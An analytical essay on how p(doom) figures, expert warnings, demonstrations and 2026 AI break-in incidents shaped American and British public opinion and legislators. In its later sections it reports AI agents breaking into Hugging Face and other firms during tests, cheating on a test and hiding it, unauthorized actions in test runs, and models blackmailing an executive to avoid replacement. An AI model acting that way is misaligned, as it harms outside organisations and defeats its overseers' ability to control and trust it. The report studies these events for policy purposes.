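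Experiments on climate change offer a model for testing how p(doom) figures affect the public. Researchers tell some people that about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and compare their answers with those of people who weren't told. Their results would be a poor guide to the effects of p(doom), though, because the two percentages mean different things. The climate figure measures agreement among scientists and suggests that the matter is settled. "A 10 percent chance of extinction" expresses doubt, and a listener can reasonably take it to mean that extinction probably won't happen. The closest equivalent in the AI debate, "half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance", could be confusing simply because it combines a share of experts with a probability.

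### What Americans supported in 2023

Polls show what the public was willing to support, though they can't isolate the effect of a published probability either. In the same June 2023 survey of 2,407 adults, Rethink Priorities showed people the Center for AI Safety's statement a few days after its release. It estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that 26 percent disagreed.

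The next month, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters found that 70 percent agreed with the same sentence. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution, commissioned the poll, which Kestin and Soares cite. The 11-point gap may reflect differences between adults and voters, or in how the two pollsters recruited people and what answers they offered. The gap is much larger than most effects an experiment on risk figures would be designed to detect, so comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to measure the effect of a warning.

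Rethink Priorities also studied why people disagreed with the statement. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that, of those who disagreed, 36 percent thought other problems mattered more, with climate change a common example, and only 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. If these shares hold for the whole public, about 6 percent of Americans disagreed because they thought AI wouldn't kill everyone. A better-supported risk figure might persuade some of them, but it would do less to persuade people who already put climate change first.

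Support for action was high, though it depended on the question. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and estimated that 70 percent of the public would say yes. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55 percent in favor.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause was also popular. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and were worried about "profound risks to society and humanity", so respondents read an expert warning before being asked whether they agreed with it. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It found 51 percent in favor of a pause and 25 percent against, while YouGov polls that tried three wordings found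 58 to 61 percent in favor. The more neutral question may explain the difference, but one of YouGov's three wordings also included an opposing argument, and 60 percent still supported a pause.

The threat of legal enforcement doesn't seem to have put many people off an AI pause, even though a voluntary pause is easier to support. AI Impacts' roundup of polls includes one in which the AI Policy Institute asked about a "legally enforced" pause, which 49 percent supported and 25 percent opposed. That is close to Rethink Priorities' result. However, few people had thought about either kind of pause, and answering any of these polls didn't commit them to much.

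### Awareness up to 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more people to know about the risk of human extinction, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause it within a hundred years. It then counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers. The group leaves AI out of the question because naming it would suggest the answer.

The share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey, according to Otto, who reported the results for the group. With samples of about 300 people, chance could explain the rise from 12 to 15 percent but would not easily explain the rise to 24. Otto calls the method rough and notes that some participants didn't take the questions seriously. Still, the group asked the same question each time, so its trend is more informative than a comparison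 of unrelated polls.

The awareness can't have come only from risk figures. ChatGPT appeared days before the group's first survey, and over the following years people read about AI in schools, offices and films, as well as scientists' warnings. To learn what part the figures played, the group could ask people who mention AI where they heard about the danger and whether they remember a number.

### Before and after the September warnings

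The available polls are only an indirect measure of how the public reacted to Coxon and Hubinger. A question about extinction asked in August 2026 and again in late September would have come closest to measuring that reaction. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20 did repeat one question from August. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March.

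If the August poll was about as large, chance alone would produce a difference of 3 points or more over 10% of the time. The pollster would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll to detect such a change reliably. The question also covers everything people dislike about AI, from job losses to noisy data centers. A rise after September 8 could have come from the warnings, from Amodei's call for a slowdown, or from something unrelated to extinction.

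The same poll does show that the debate reached a wide audience. About 69 percent of respondents had followed reports that leading AI companies wanted slower development and closer oversight. Fifty-five percent thought slowing AI development was good, and 13 percent thought it was bad.

For a Politico poll on whether AI will destroy humanity, the London research firm Public First (not the super PAC network of the same name) surveyed 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

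In October 2025, a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found a lower share, 53 percent, who thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The difference may not reflect an increase in concern, because someone who sees a "moderate risk" of a disaster may not think it likely. The 2023 polls show how much such differences in wording affect the results.

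| Poll | Outcome and time span | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI causes human extinction; no time limit | Somewhat or very likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes human extinction within 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes human extinction within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% |
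| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |

In polls from April 2023, the share of Americans who appeared to expect extinction from AI ranged from 9 to 44 percent. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed fivefold within a month, so most of the difference must come from the polls' time spans, answer options and methods. Campaigners can get a more alarming result by leaving out the time limit, as speakers often do when they give a p(doom).

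Support for a pause looks steadier. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted it to continue. The corresponding figures in Rethink Priorities' poll, more than three years earlier, were 51 and 25 percent. The questions differ, so these results can't rule out a small rise or fall, but they give no sign that years of widely quoted risk figures, or the previous week's warnings, produced a large new majority for stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

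### How much people care

People can agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and still rarely think about it. In April 2023, 44 percent of respondents told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction. That month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. When people chose the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4 percent picked AI, fewer than picked asteroids, while 42 percent picked nuclear war.

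In a Rethink Priorities survey, people who expected AI to do more harm than good overall were more likely to worry than people who expected it to cause extinction within fifty years. Rethink Priorities suggests this is because harms such as lost jobs are easier to imagine than extinction. But the question about harm and good was broad, so it may simply have captured more kinds of concern.

AI was still a low priority for the public in June 2025, when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. Yet around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. A legislator who saw only one of these results might expect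 voters never to notice a strict law or to reward it, depending on which result it was.

By October 2026 more people seemed to want the government to act. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans held that view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

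But almost as many people gave a high rating to protecting workers, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He would count as a supporter of human control in the poll, but he might not vote for a candidate who promised to prevent extinction and said nothing about trucks.

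The November exit polls don't make clear how many people voted with extinction in mind. Pollsters could learn more by asking people to choose between imaginary candidates with randomly assigned positions on several issues, such as AI safety laws, data centers, jobs and taxes. If a promise to prevent an AI catastrophe won few votes in such a poll, a legislator could reasonably conclude that most people who agree with the extinction statement are not voting on it.

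## What moves legislators and officials

Researchers have tested messages about AI on legislators much less often than on the public. The most relevant trial dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and didn't test a risk figure. The other evidence is mostly campaigners' accounts of their own meetings and legislators' remarks to reporters.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), was about Robert Williams, whom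 police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the background message, and stories raised it by 34 percent. If 5 percent of offices had responded to the background message, these relative increases would put the other two rates at 6.4 and 6.7 percent, which are too close to tell apart with about 2,400 offices in each group. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition.

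A good story may get a legislator's attention as well as technical information does, but a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily support the bill. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can lower state legislators' support for childcare policies, although campaigners generally assume that stories help. A risk figure could likewise get a legislator to open an email but make the sender's bill look less reasonable.

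Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff followed up the experiment in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) by inviting 7,355 state legislators to answer a survey about AI. Only 129 responded, less than 2 percent. They came from 44 states and looked fairly typical, except that Republicans were slightly overrepresented, but people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early AI laws won support from both parties, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. They argue that endorsements from technology executives or civil rights groups can provoke partisan opposition. If this also applies to extinction risk, Hinton's figure should meet less partisan resistance than Amodei's. However, the laws they studied date from 2019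 to 2022 and covered specific uses of AI.

Other surveys provide less evidence about warnings. Republican local officials in the United States moved to majority support for regulating AI between 2022 and 2023, while Democratic officials supported it more strongly and consistently. ChatGPT came out during that period, so it is hard to attribute the change to any one message. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides surveyed wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. This shows who the aides think should regulate AI, but not what persuaded them that it should be regulated.

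A controlled trial could test whether risk figures influence legislators. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the researcher Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 members of a Southern state legislature to brief them on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of members he had briefed on a bill with those of members he hadn't. A campaign group could run a similar trial on AI by giving every legislator the same briefing but including a risk figure in only half of the meetings.

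### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, whose campaign statement more than 100 British parliamentarians have signed, has published the most detailed accounts of meetings with lawmakers. The first, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. She found that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of programs like ChatGPT. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes."

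García Martínez opens by quoting the Center for AI Safety's statement and handing the lawmaker the list of people who signed it. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the heads of the AI companies, and waits while the lawmaker reads the names. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the lawmaker will ask how, and a campaigner doesn't have the standing to convince them.

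She waits until then to explain why the signatories are worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but AI systems learn from data, so even their developers don't fully understand how they work. She shortens this to "AI is grown, not built", because a lawmaker who supports the campaign has to be able to explain that support to constituents. A percentage is also easy to repeat, but if a constituent asked where it came from, the lawmaker probably wouldn't know.

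Her pitch includes percentages, but none is an estimate of risk. She cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 percent of people in Britain supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. She also quotes Amodei's guess that researchers understand about 3 percent of how AI systems work. That guess is no more precise than his p(doom), but it supports her explanation of the danger and doesn't require a prediction about the future.

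García Martínez's second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), puts more weight on having a specific request. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and she now mentions practical steps earlier in the meeting. She also recalls that when ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaign's own totals show that they were wrong.

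| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters | Share who signed after a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | – | About 33% |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | More than 100 | – |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 | 125 | About 48.5% |

These results are good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't put off every legislator, but much weaker evidence about which part of the pitch works. García Martínez is describing her own employer's campaign, the lawmakers had all agreed to a meeting, and no comparison group heard a different pitch. She reports that most lawmakers are too polite to call an argument stupid, so she counts only actions such as signing or making an introduction. A lawmaker who didn't sign could have disliked the word "extinction", doubted the experts or been busy.

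The rising share of lawmakers who signed can also be explained by the influence of colleagues and constituents, rather than by the content of the briefing. Once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had joined, they began introducing García Martínez to colleagues, and new recruits could see that people they trusted had already signed. Constituents were also writing to their MPs. ControlAI now uses its British support abroad too, telling lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States that dozens of their British counterparts take the danger seriously.

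*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain, including Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The comparison suggests that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians quickly, but campaigns on other subjects can't show whether quoting a risk figure would have changed ControlAI's results.

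The organization could have found out, but only if the effect was large. Suppose it had quoted a figure in a random half of its 140 first briefings, and about half of the lawmakers signed. By the formula for survey experiments, the smallest difference it would have had a good chance of detecting is

√(2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 70) ≈ 0.24,

or 24 percentage points. A figure that raised the share of signatures from 45 to 55 percent would matter a lot to the campaign, yet would probably go unnoticed in a trial of that size.

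It is also easy to ask someone with little power to sign. The same assessment counts at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The ministers who could have introduced a government bill were therefore hearing mostly from companies. A few backbenchers went further than signing. In March 2026, Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

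### What American campaigners bring to meetings

Some American campaigners quote a risk figure. *Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026), a page of notes for volunteers meeting congressional offices, lists six "key stats to drop", including a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", attributed to Anthropic's chief executive. *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), the companion document for volunteers to leave with the offices, gives the same range in its opening summary.

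Torres (2026) drew on material from ControlAI and PauseAI, and the notes repeat several of García Martínez's tips, including the advice to accept coffee. Torres adds the probability range to García Martínez's pitch. Torres describes the outcome more accurately than Lord Fairfax did in the House of Lords, but the documents don't say when Amodei gave the range (2023) or what period it covers. Torres doesn't report how offices reacted, so nobody can compare the response to this version of the pitch with the response to ControlAI's.

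An advocate known as Orpheus met congressional staffers 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023, according to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath. García Martínez quotes another American advocate who, in meetings in December 2024, found that at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A gap in the law may be more useful to a legislator than a probability, because it immediately suggests a bill.

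### Legislators in their own words

The clearest sign that a warning can backfire comes from the Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), told Solender anonymously in September 2026 that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined "their credibility".

The remark deserves some weight because legislators rarely say such things to a campaigner's face. "Usually" also suggests that the lawmaker had met more than one such visitor. But it is one person's opinion, and Coxon's post didn't contain a probability. The lawmaker was objecting to the prediction that AI could kill everyone within a few years, and might have found "a 10 percent chance" either more or less reasonable.

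The same lawmaker, despite a low opinion of Coxon, supported creating a select committee on AI so that their own staff would not have to spend time learning about it. A legislator who does not find a warning credible can therefore still vote for a measure that its author wants.

It is hard to find legislators who clearly say that a risk figure changed their minds. Ted Cruz comes closest. Musk's estimate shocked him, but he then led the effort to block state AI laws.

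Ted Lieu has been more open about what would persuade him to legislate. In 2023 he said that advanced AI had "freaked" him out, and according to the assessment of ControlAI's campaign, he was the first sitting legislator anywhere to sign a statement on extinction risk. By 2024 he doubted that Congress had to crack down on the most advanced models. In Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he said that perhaps people should be scared, but that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm" before legislating.

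Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act responds to that request by listing the events that would allow the government to step in. Fear seems to have been enough to get Lieu to sign, but not to introduce a bill. He introduced the bill just after the Hugging Face breach, though, so a real incident may have done more than any argument to prompt it.

Lobbyists can also make legislators less worried. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House task force on AI with Lieu, told Politico that more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous. Politico noted that he had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. Despite those doubts, he later supported outside audits by helping write the FRONTIER Act.

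When members of Congress describe their own worries about AI, many name a specific problem. At a roundtable in April 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images made with a real person's likeness. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential", but a person could have either of these concerns without believing that AI will cause extinction.

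Others accept the larger danger without putting a number on it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, told a hearing on competition with China that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe", whichever country made it. After Coxon's post, the Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman called regulation "so straightforward" because everyone, "including the industry", wanted it. He could have known that companies were asking for rules without hearing their employees' estimates of the risk.

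### Three reactions to a number

A risk figure might persuade a legislator by showing that experts are serious. Saying "10 percent" in public takes some courage for a scientist, so the legislator may conclude that the worry is real without taking the number literally. If so, who gives the figure should matter much more than whether it is 10 or 20 percent, and a list of eminent names without a figure should work nearly as well. ControlAI's success fits this explanation, but it doesn't show whether adding a figure to the names would have won more or fewer signatures.

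A legislator might instead dismiss the number as guesswork. Including it in a warning would then make the speaker less credible than giving the warning alone, especially to listeners who ask how anyone calculated it. Credibility would suffer most when experts give wildly different answers, as they did when senators asked for their p(doom) in 2023. The ranking member was put off by a prediction without a number, so that comment doesn't support this view as much as it seems to.

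A third reaction is to ask why a company would keep building something that its own staff think might kill everyone. García Martínez has heard two answers that weaken her case. Some parliamentarians say that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. One assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, adding, "That is what boards are for!" Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's 10 percent for either a blunder or calculated marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

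But the question can also lead to an argument for regulation. If each company believes that a less careful rival would overtake it, none will stop on its own, and only a government can make them all slow down. A campaigner who quotes Amodei's figure should be ready to explain this race. Hinton's figure will probably raise the question less often, because he no longer works for an AI company. García Martínez answers the charge of hype by pointing to Hinton and to employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out.

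Her experience shows that the names of chief executives on the extinction statement are enough to provoke this question, even without a risk figure. It also shows why the three reactions are hard to separate. The same legislator could take Hinton more seriously because of his number, doubt the number, and wonder why Amodei runs Anthropic.

Campaigners could still learn how legislators respond to risk figures without running an experiment. García Martínez already takes a notebook to meetings to record what lawmakers ask. Volunteers who quote a risk figure could write down the first question they get in response. "How do they know?" would suggest that the legislator doubts the number, "Then why don't they stop?" that the legislator doubts the company, and "What should we do?" that the legislator has accepted the warning.

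## From probabilities to demonstrated capabilities and incidents

Campaigners can answer "How do they know?" more easily in 2026 than in 2023. Alongside the risk figures, advocates of regulation now show legislators what AI systems can do, give them test results and describe real break-ins. Torres's handout for congressional offices, for example, gives Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent and also reports that AI systems have escaped secured environments and deceived researchers in tests. Even in 2023, most expert witnesses left percentages out of their prepared statements.

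### The same people, with more to show

Stuart Russell argued from principle in the Senate in July 2023. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, he said that because nobody knew how to control AGI, building it could be catastrophic, "up to and including human extinction". That December, Bengio acknowledged that nobody had reproduced the dangers in a laboratory. Amodei's warning about biological weapons was closer to a test result, because it drew on a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Capabilities were therefore already part of the debate, but advocates had little evidence about them.

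In June 2024, Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told a California committee how long such tests take and what they cost. On September 30, 2026, he told a US Senate subcommittee what OpenAI's agents had done during a cybersecurity test. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

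No witness gives a probability of catastrophe in Liu's account of the hearing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had put his p(doom) at 70 percent in 2024, instead described how companies might put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. Ruben Gallego asked another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," explaining that researchers had already seen it in an OpenAI model the year before.

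Ajeya Cotra was known for forecasts, but Sanders invited her to brief senators alongside Hinton and Tegmark as an investigator of the Hugging Face breach, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. She and two colleagues had spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, analyzing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). They concluded that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their test answers that OpenAI never ran.

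A senator could ask Cotra what was in the transcripts, whereas Hinton's figure rests on his own judgment. Stan thought her account might shift senators' attention from how capable AI systems are to who is watching them. Tegmark said afterward that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but he is not a neutral judge because he had spent years trying to bring that about.

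Paul Christiano gave detailed percentages in 2023. In September 2026, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", but his remarks quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) include no number. The same article, however, reports that Hinton endorsed a figure of 10 percent.

People can also talk about tests to avoid talking about catastrophe. At a House hearing in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark pressed for testing, but Zvi complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark "constantly pulled back from the brink". Even so, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer.

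### Demonstrations for legislators

CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, builds live software demonstrations of what AI can do and has given more than 100 briefings. It calls the demonstrations "a new kind of evidence", in contrast to research papers and abstract discussion. CivAI doesn't mention risk figures, so its founders may never have considered using them.

In May 2025 the group showed California legislative staff fake phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and a false news story about polling stations closing because of threats. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic Assembly member, let the founders clone his voice and image. He called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. The founders don't recommend particular policies. One of them, Siddharth Hiregowdara, said he wanted legislators to act on "the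 actual present state of the technology".

Deepfakes are an easy subject for this approach because they are already causing harm. Montana had just become the 25th state with a law on deepfakes in elections, so legislators didn't need a demonstration to act. Demonstrations are more useful for harms that haven't happened yet.

CivAI also took a private demonstration about biological weapons to about two dozen offices in Washington. In TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, a reporter describes watching older models from Google and Anthropic produce what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The reporter couldn't tell whether they would work. Google said it couldn't verify the research, and in Anthropic's own trials, its model had fallen short of the company's threshold for danger. Hiregowdara said independent biologists and virologists had found the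 steps "by and large correct".

The demonstration was better evidence than a risk figure, but on a narrower question. Hiregowdara recalled that an AI company's lobbyists had told senior staff in one congressional office that guardrails prevented such answers. Two weeks later, CivAI showed the staff a model giving those answers, which exposed a gap in the lobbyists' claim that a risk figure could not have revealed. The lobbyists may have had newer models in mind, which TIME says resist such requests better, but the staff now knew what to ask them.

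The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building in February 2025. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois and many congressional staffers tried tools that designed viruses, faked voices and misreported where drones were. The group wrote in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) that it was "confident" the exhibition would help motivate Congress to legislate. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by December 2026.

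Palisade Research has tried a less frightening demonstration. In test briefings, its staff gave people a simple cipher to think about, then let them watch an AI model work through hypotheses and solve it. People stopped objecting that AI can't really think. An earlier version used graduate-level mathematics and had much less effect because nobody could follow the problem. Legislators may also learn more from a modest ability they can judge themselves than from an alarming one they have to take on trust.

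### Published tests

AI companies publish some of this evidence in system cards, which report how a new model did in safety tests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help novices make biological weapons, though they had not shown that it would. Less than two years earlier, Amodei had told the Senate to expect this kind of danger within two to three years.

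An advocate writing in *Best practices already exist* reports using another Anthropic study, on "agentic misalignment", in most presentations to policymakers and calls it "essential". The researchers gave models from several companies access to email at a fictional firm. Many of the models tried to blackmail an executive after learning that the firm planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they said they had seen nothing like it in real use.

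In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 percent) on seven models, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). Other testers with the same models could check this percentage by repeating the tests, which is not possible with a p(doom). The overall rate does not show how much the models differed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The rate also covers only unauthorized actions in tests, and a campaigner could easily present it as something more alarming.

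METR examined loss of control more directly in the spring of 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge.

Legislators can use evidence about capabilities without mentioning extinction. On June 4, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, opened a House hearing by describing models that find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own. He noted that the developer of the most advanced one had considered it too dangerous to release publicly (transcript by Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach almost seven weeks later.

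### How politicians used the break-ins

Four companies disclosed break-ins between July and September 2026, all of them during tests.

| Disclosed | Company | What its systems did |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Broke into three organizations, as staff found by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | Broke into another company during a test run by the security firm Irregular |
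| September 18 | Google | Broke into three companies in May; Google disclosed it after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* |

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which includes this list, credits the incidents with widening support for people who had long asked for caution. Anthropic's numbers also help explain why such events keep happening. If each of its three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, which is low but still enough to produce three incidents in 141,000 runs.

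Politicians and advocacy groups used the Hugging Face breach to argue for different remedies. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Lieu and Moran cited it in support of their kill switch bill. Jay Obernolte cited it to argue for more resources for the federal center that tests AI models. After Anthropic's disclosure, Lori Trahan said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," and asked Congress to pass her bill on audits. Dozens of groups, including Public Citizen, Indivisible and Climate Defenders, wanted an investigation. At the September hearing, Josh Hawley proposed that developers pay for the damage their systems cause. They could all use the same event because they didn't have to agree about extinction.

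Some of the remedies predated the breach. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week as OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the disclosure. The sponsors had probably written most of both bills by then, so the breach likely changed their arguments more than their proposals.

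The break-ins are more likely to have changed Greg Casar's mind, although Sanders could also have persuaded him. Until July 29, Casar had focused on sharing AI's economic benefits and had not advocated a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. That day he demanded public hearings with the heads of AI companies, citing national security and jobs. In September he and Sanders introduced their bill to ban superintelligence.

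Other members of Congress seem to have responded to both the incidents and the warnings. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) made Hawley's investigation of OpenAI public on September 10, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach but only two days after Coxon and Hubinger posted. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Hawley used the recent warnings of existential risk to support his inquiry. Sanders also cited Coxon's post in his letter inviting senators to his briefing. Congress's summer break may explain some of the delay after OpenAI's disclosure, and the investigation by Cotra and her colleagues came out only on August 26.

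The incidents also changed what opponents argued about. Dismissing AI hacking as speculation was no longer convincing, though the same objection still carried weight against warnings of extinction. At the September 30 hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried about falling behind China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Ernst said. Gallego replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked. House Speaker Mike Johnson had also cited competition with China in rejecting a moratorium, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). He still mocked the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years.

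### From a capability to a catastrophe

Opponents can object that tests are contrived. In the blackmail study, for example, a model that blackmails someone in a story written to tempt it might never do so at work. Henshall (2024) reported in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that governments were relying on tests that were far from ready. This weakness matters more when a test finds nothing. A model that completes a dangerous task in front of a committee can clearly do it, but if it fails, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Hobbhahn told senators that models sometimes knowingly deceive people, which makes it even harder to trust a test that finds nothing.

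The Hugging Face breach is harder to dismiss as contrived because the victim was a real company. But Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had asked its models to carry out cyberattacks in a test and had intentionally left off safeguards meant to contain them. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said the supposedly rogue model was doing its assigned task. That assignment explains why the agents were hacking, but not why they attacked an outside company and tried to hide what they had done. The incident fell short of a loss of control because OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew about them.

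Branch, who works for Public Citizen, argued that policymakers no longer needed to ask whether frontier models might one day have such abilities, only whether existing rules could handle them. For hacking he was right. For extinction, a demonstration settles only part of the question:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(harmful use, given the capability) × P(nobody stops it, given both).

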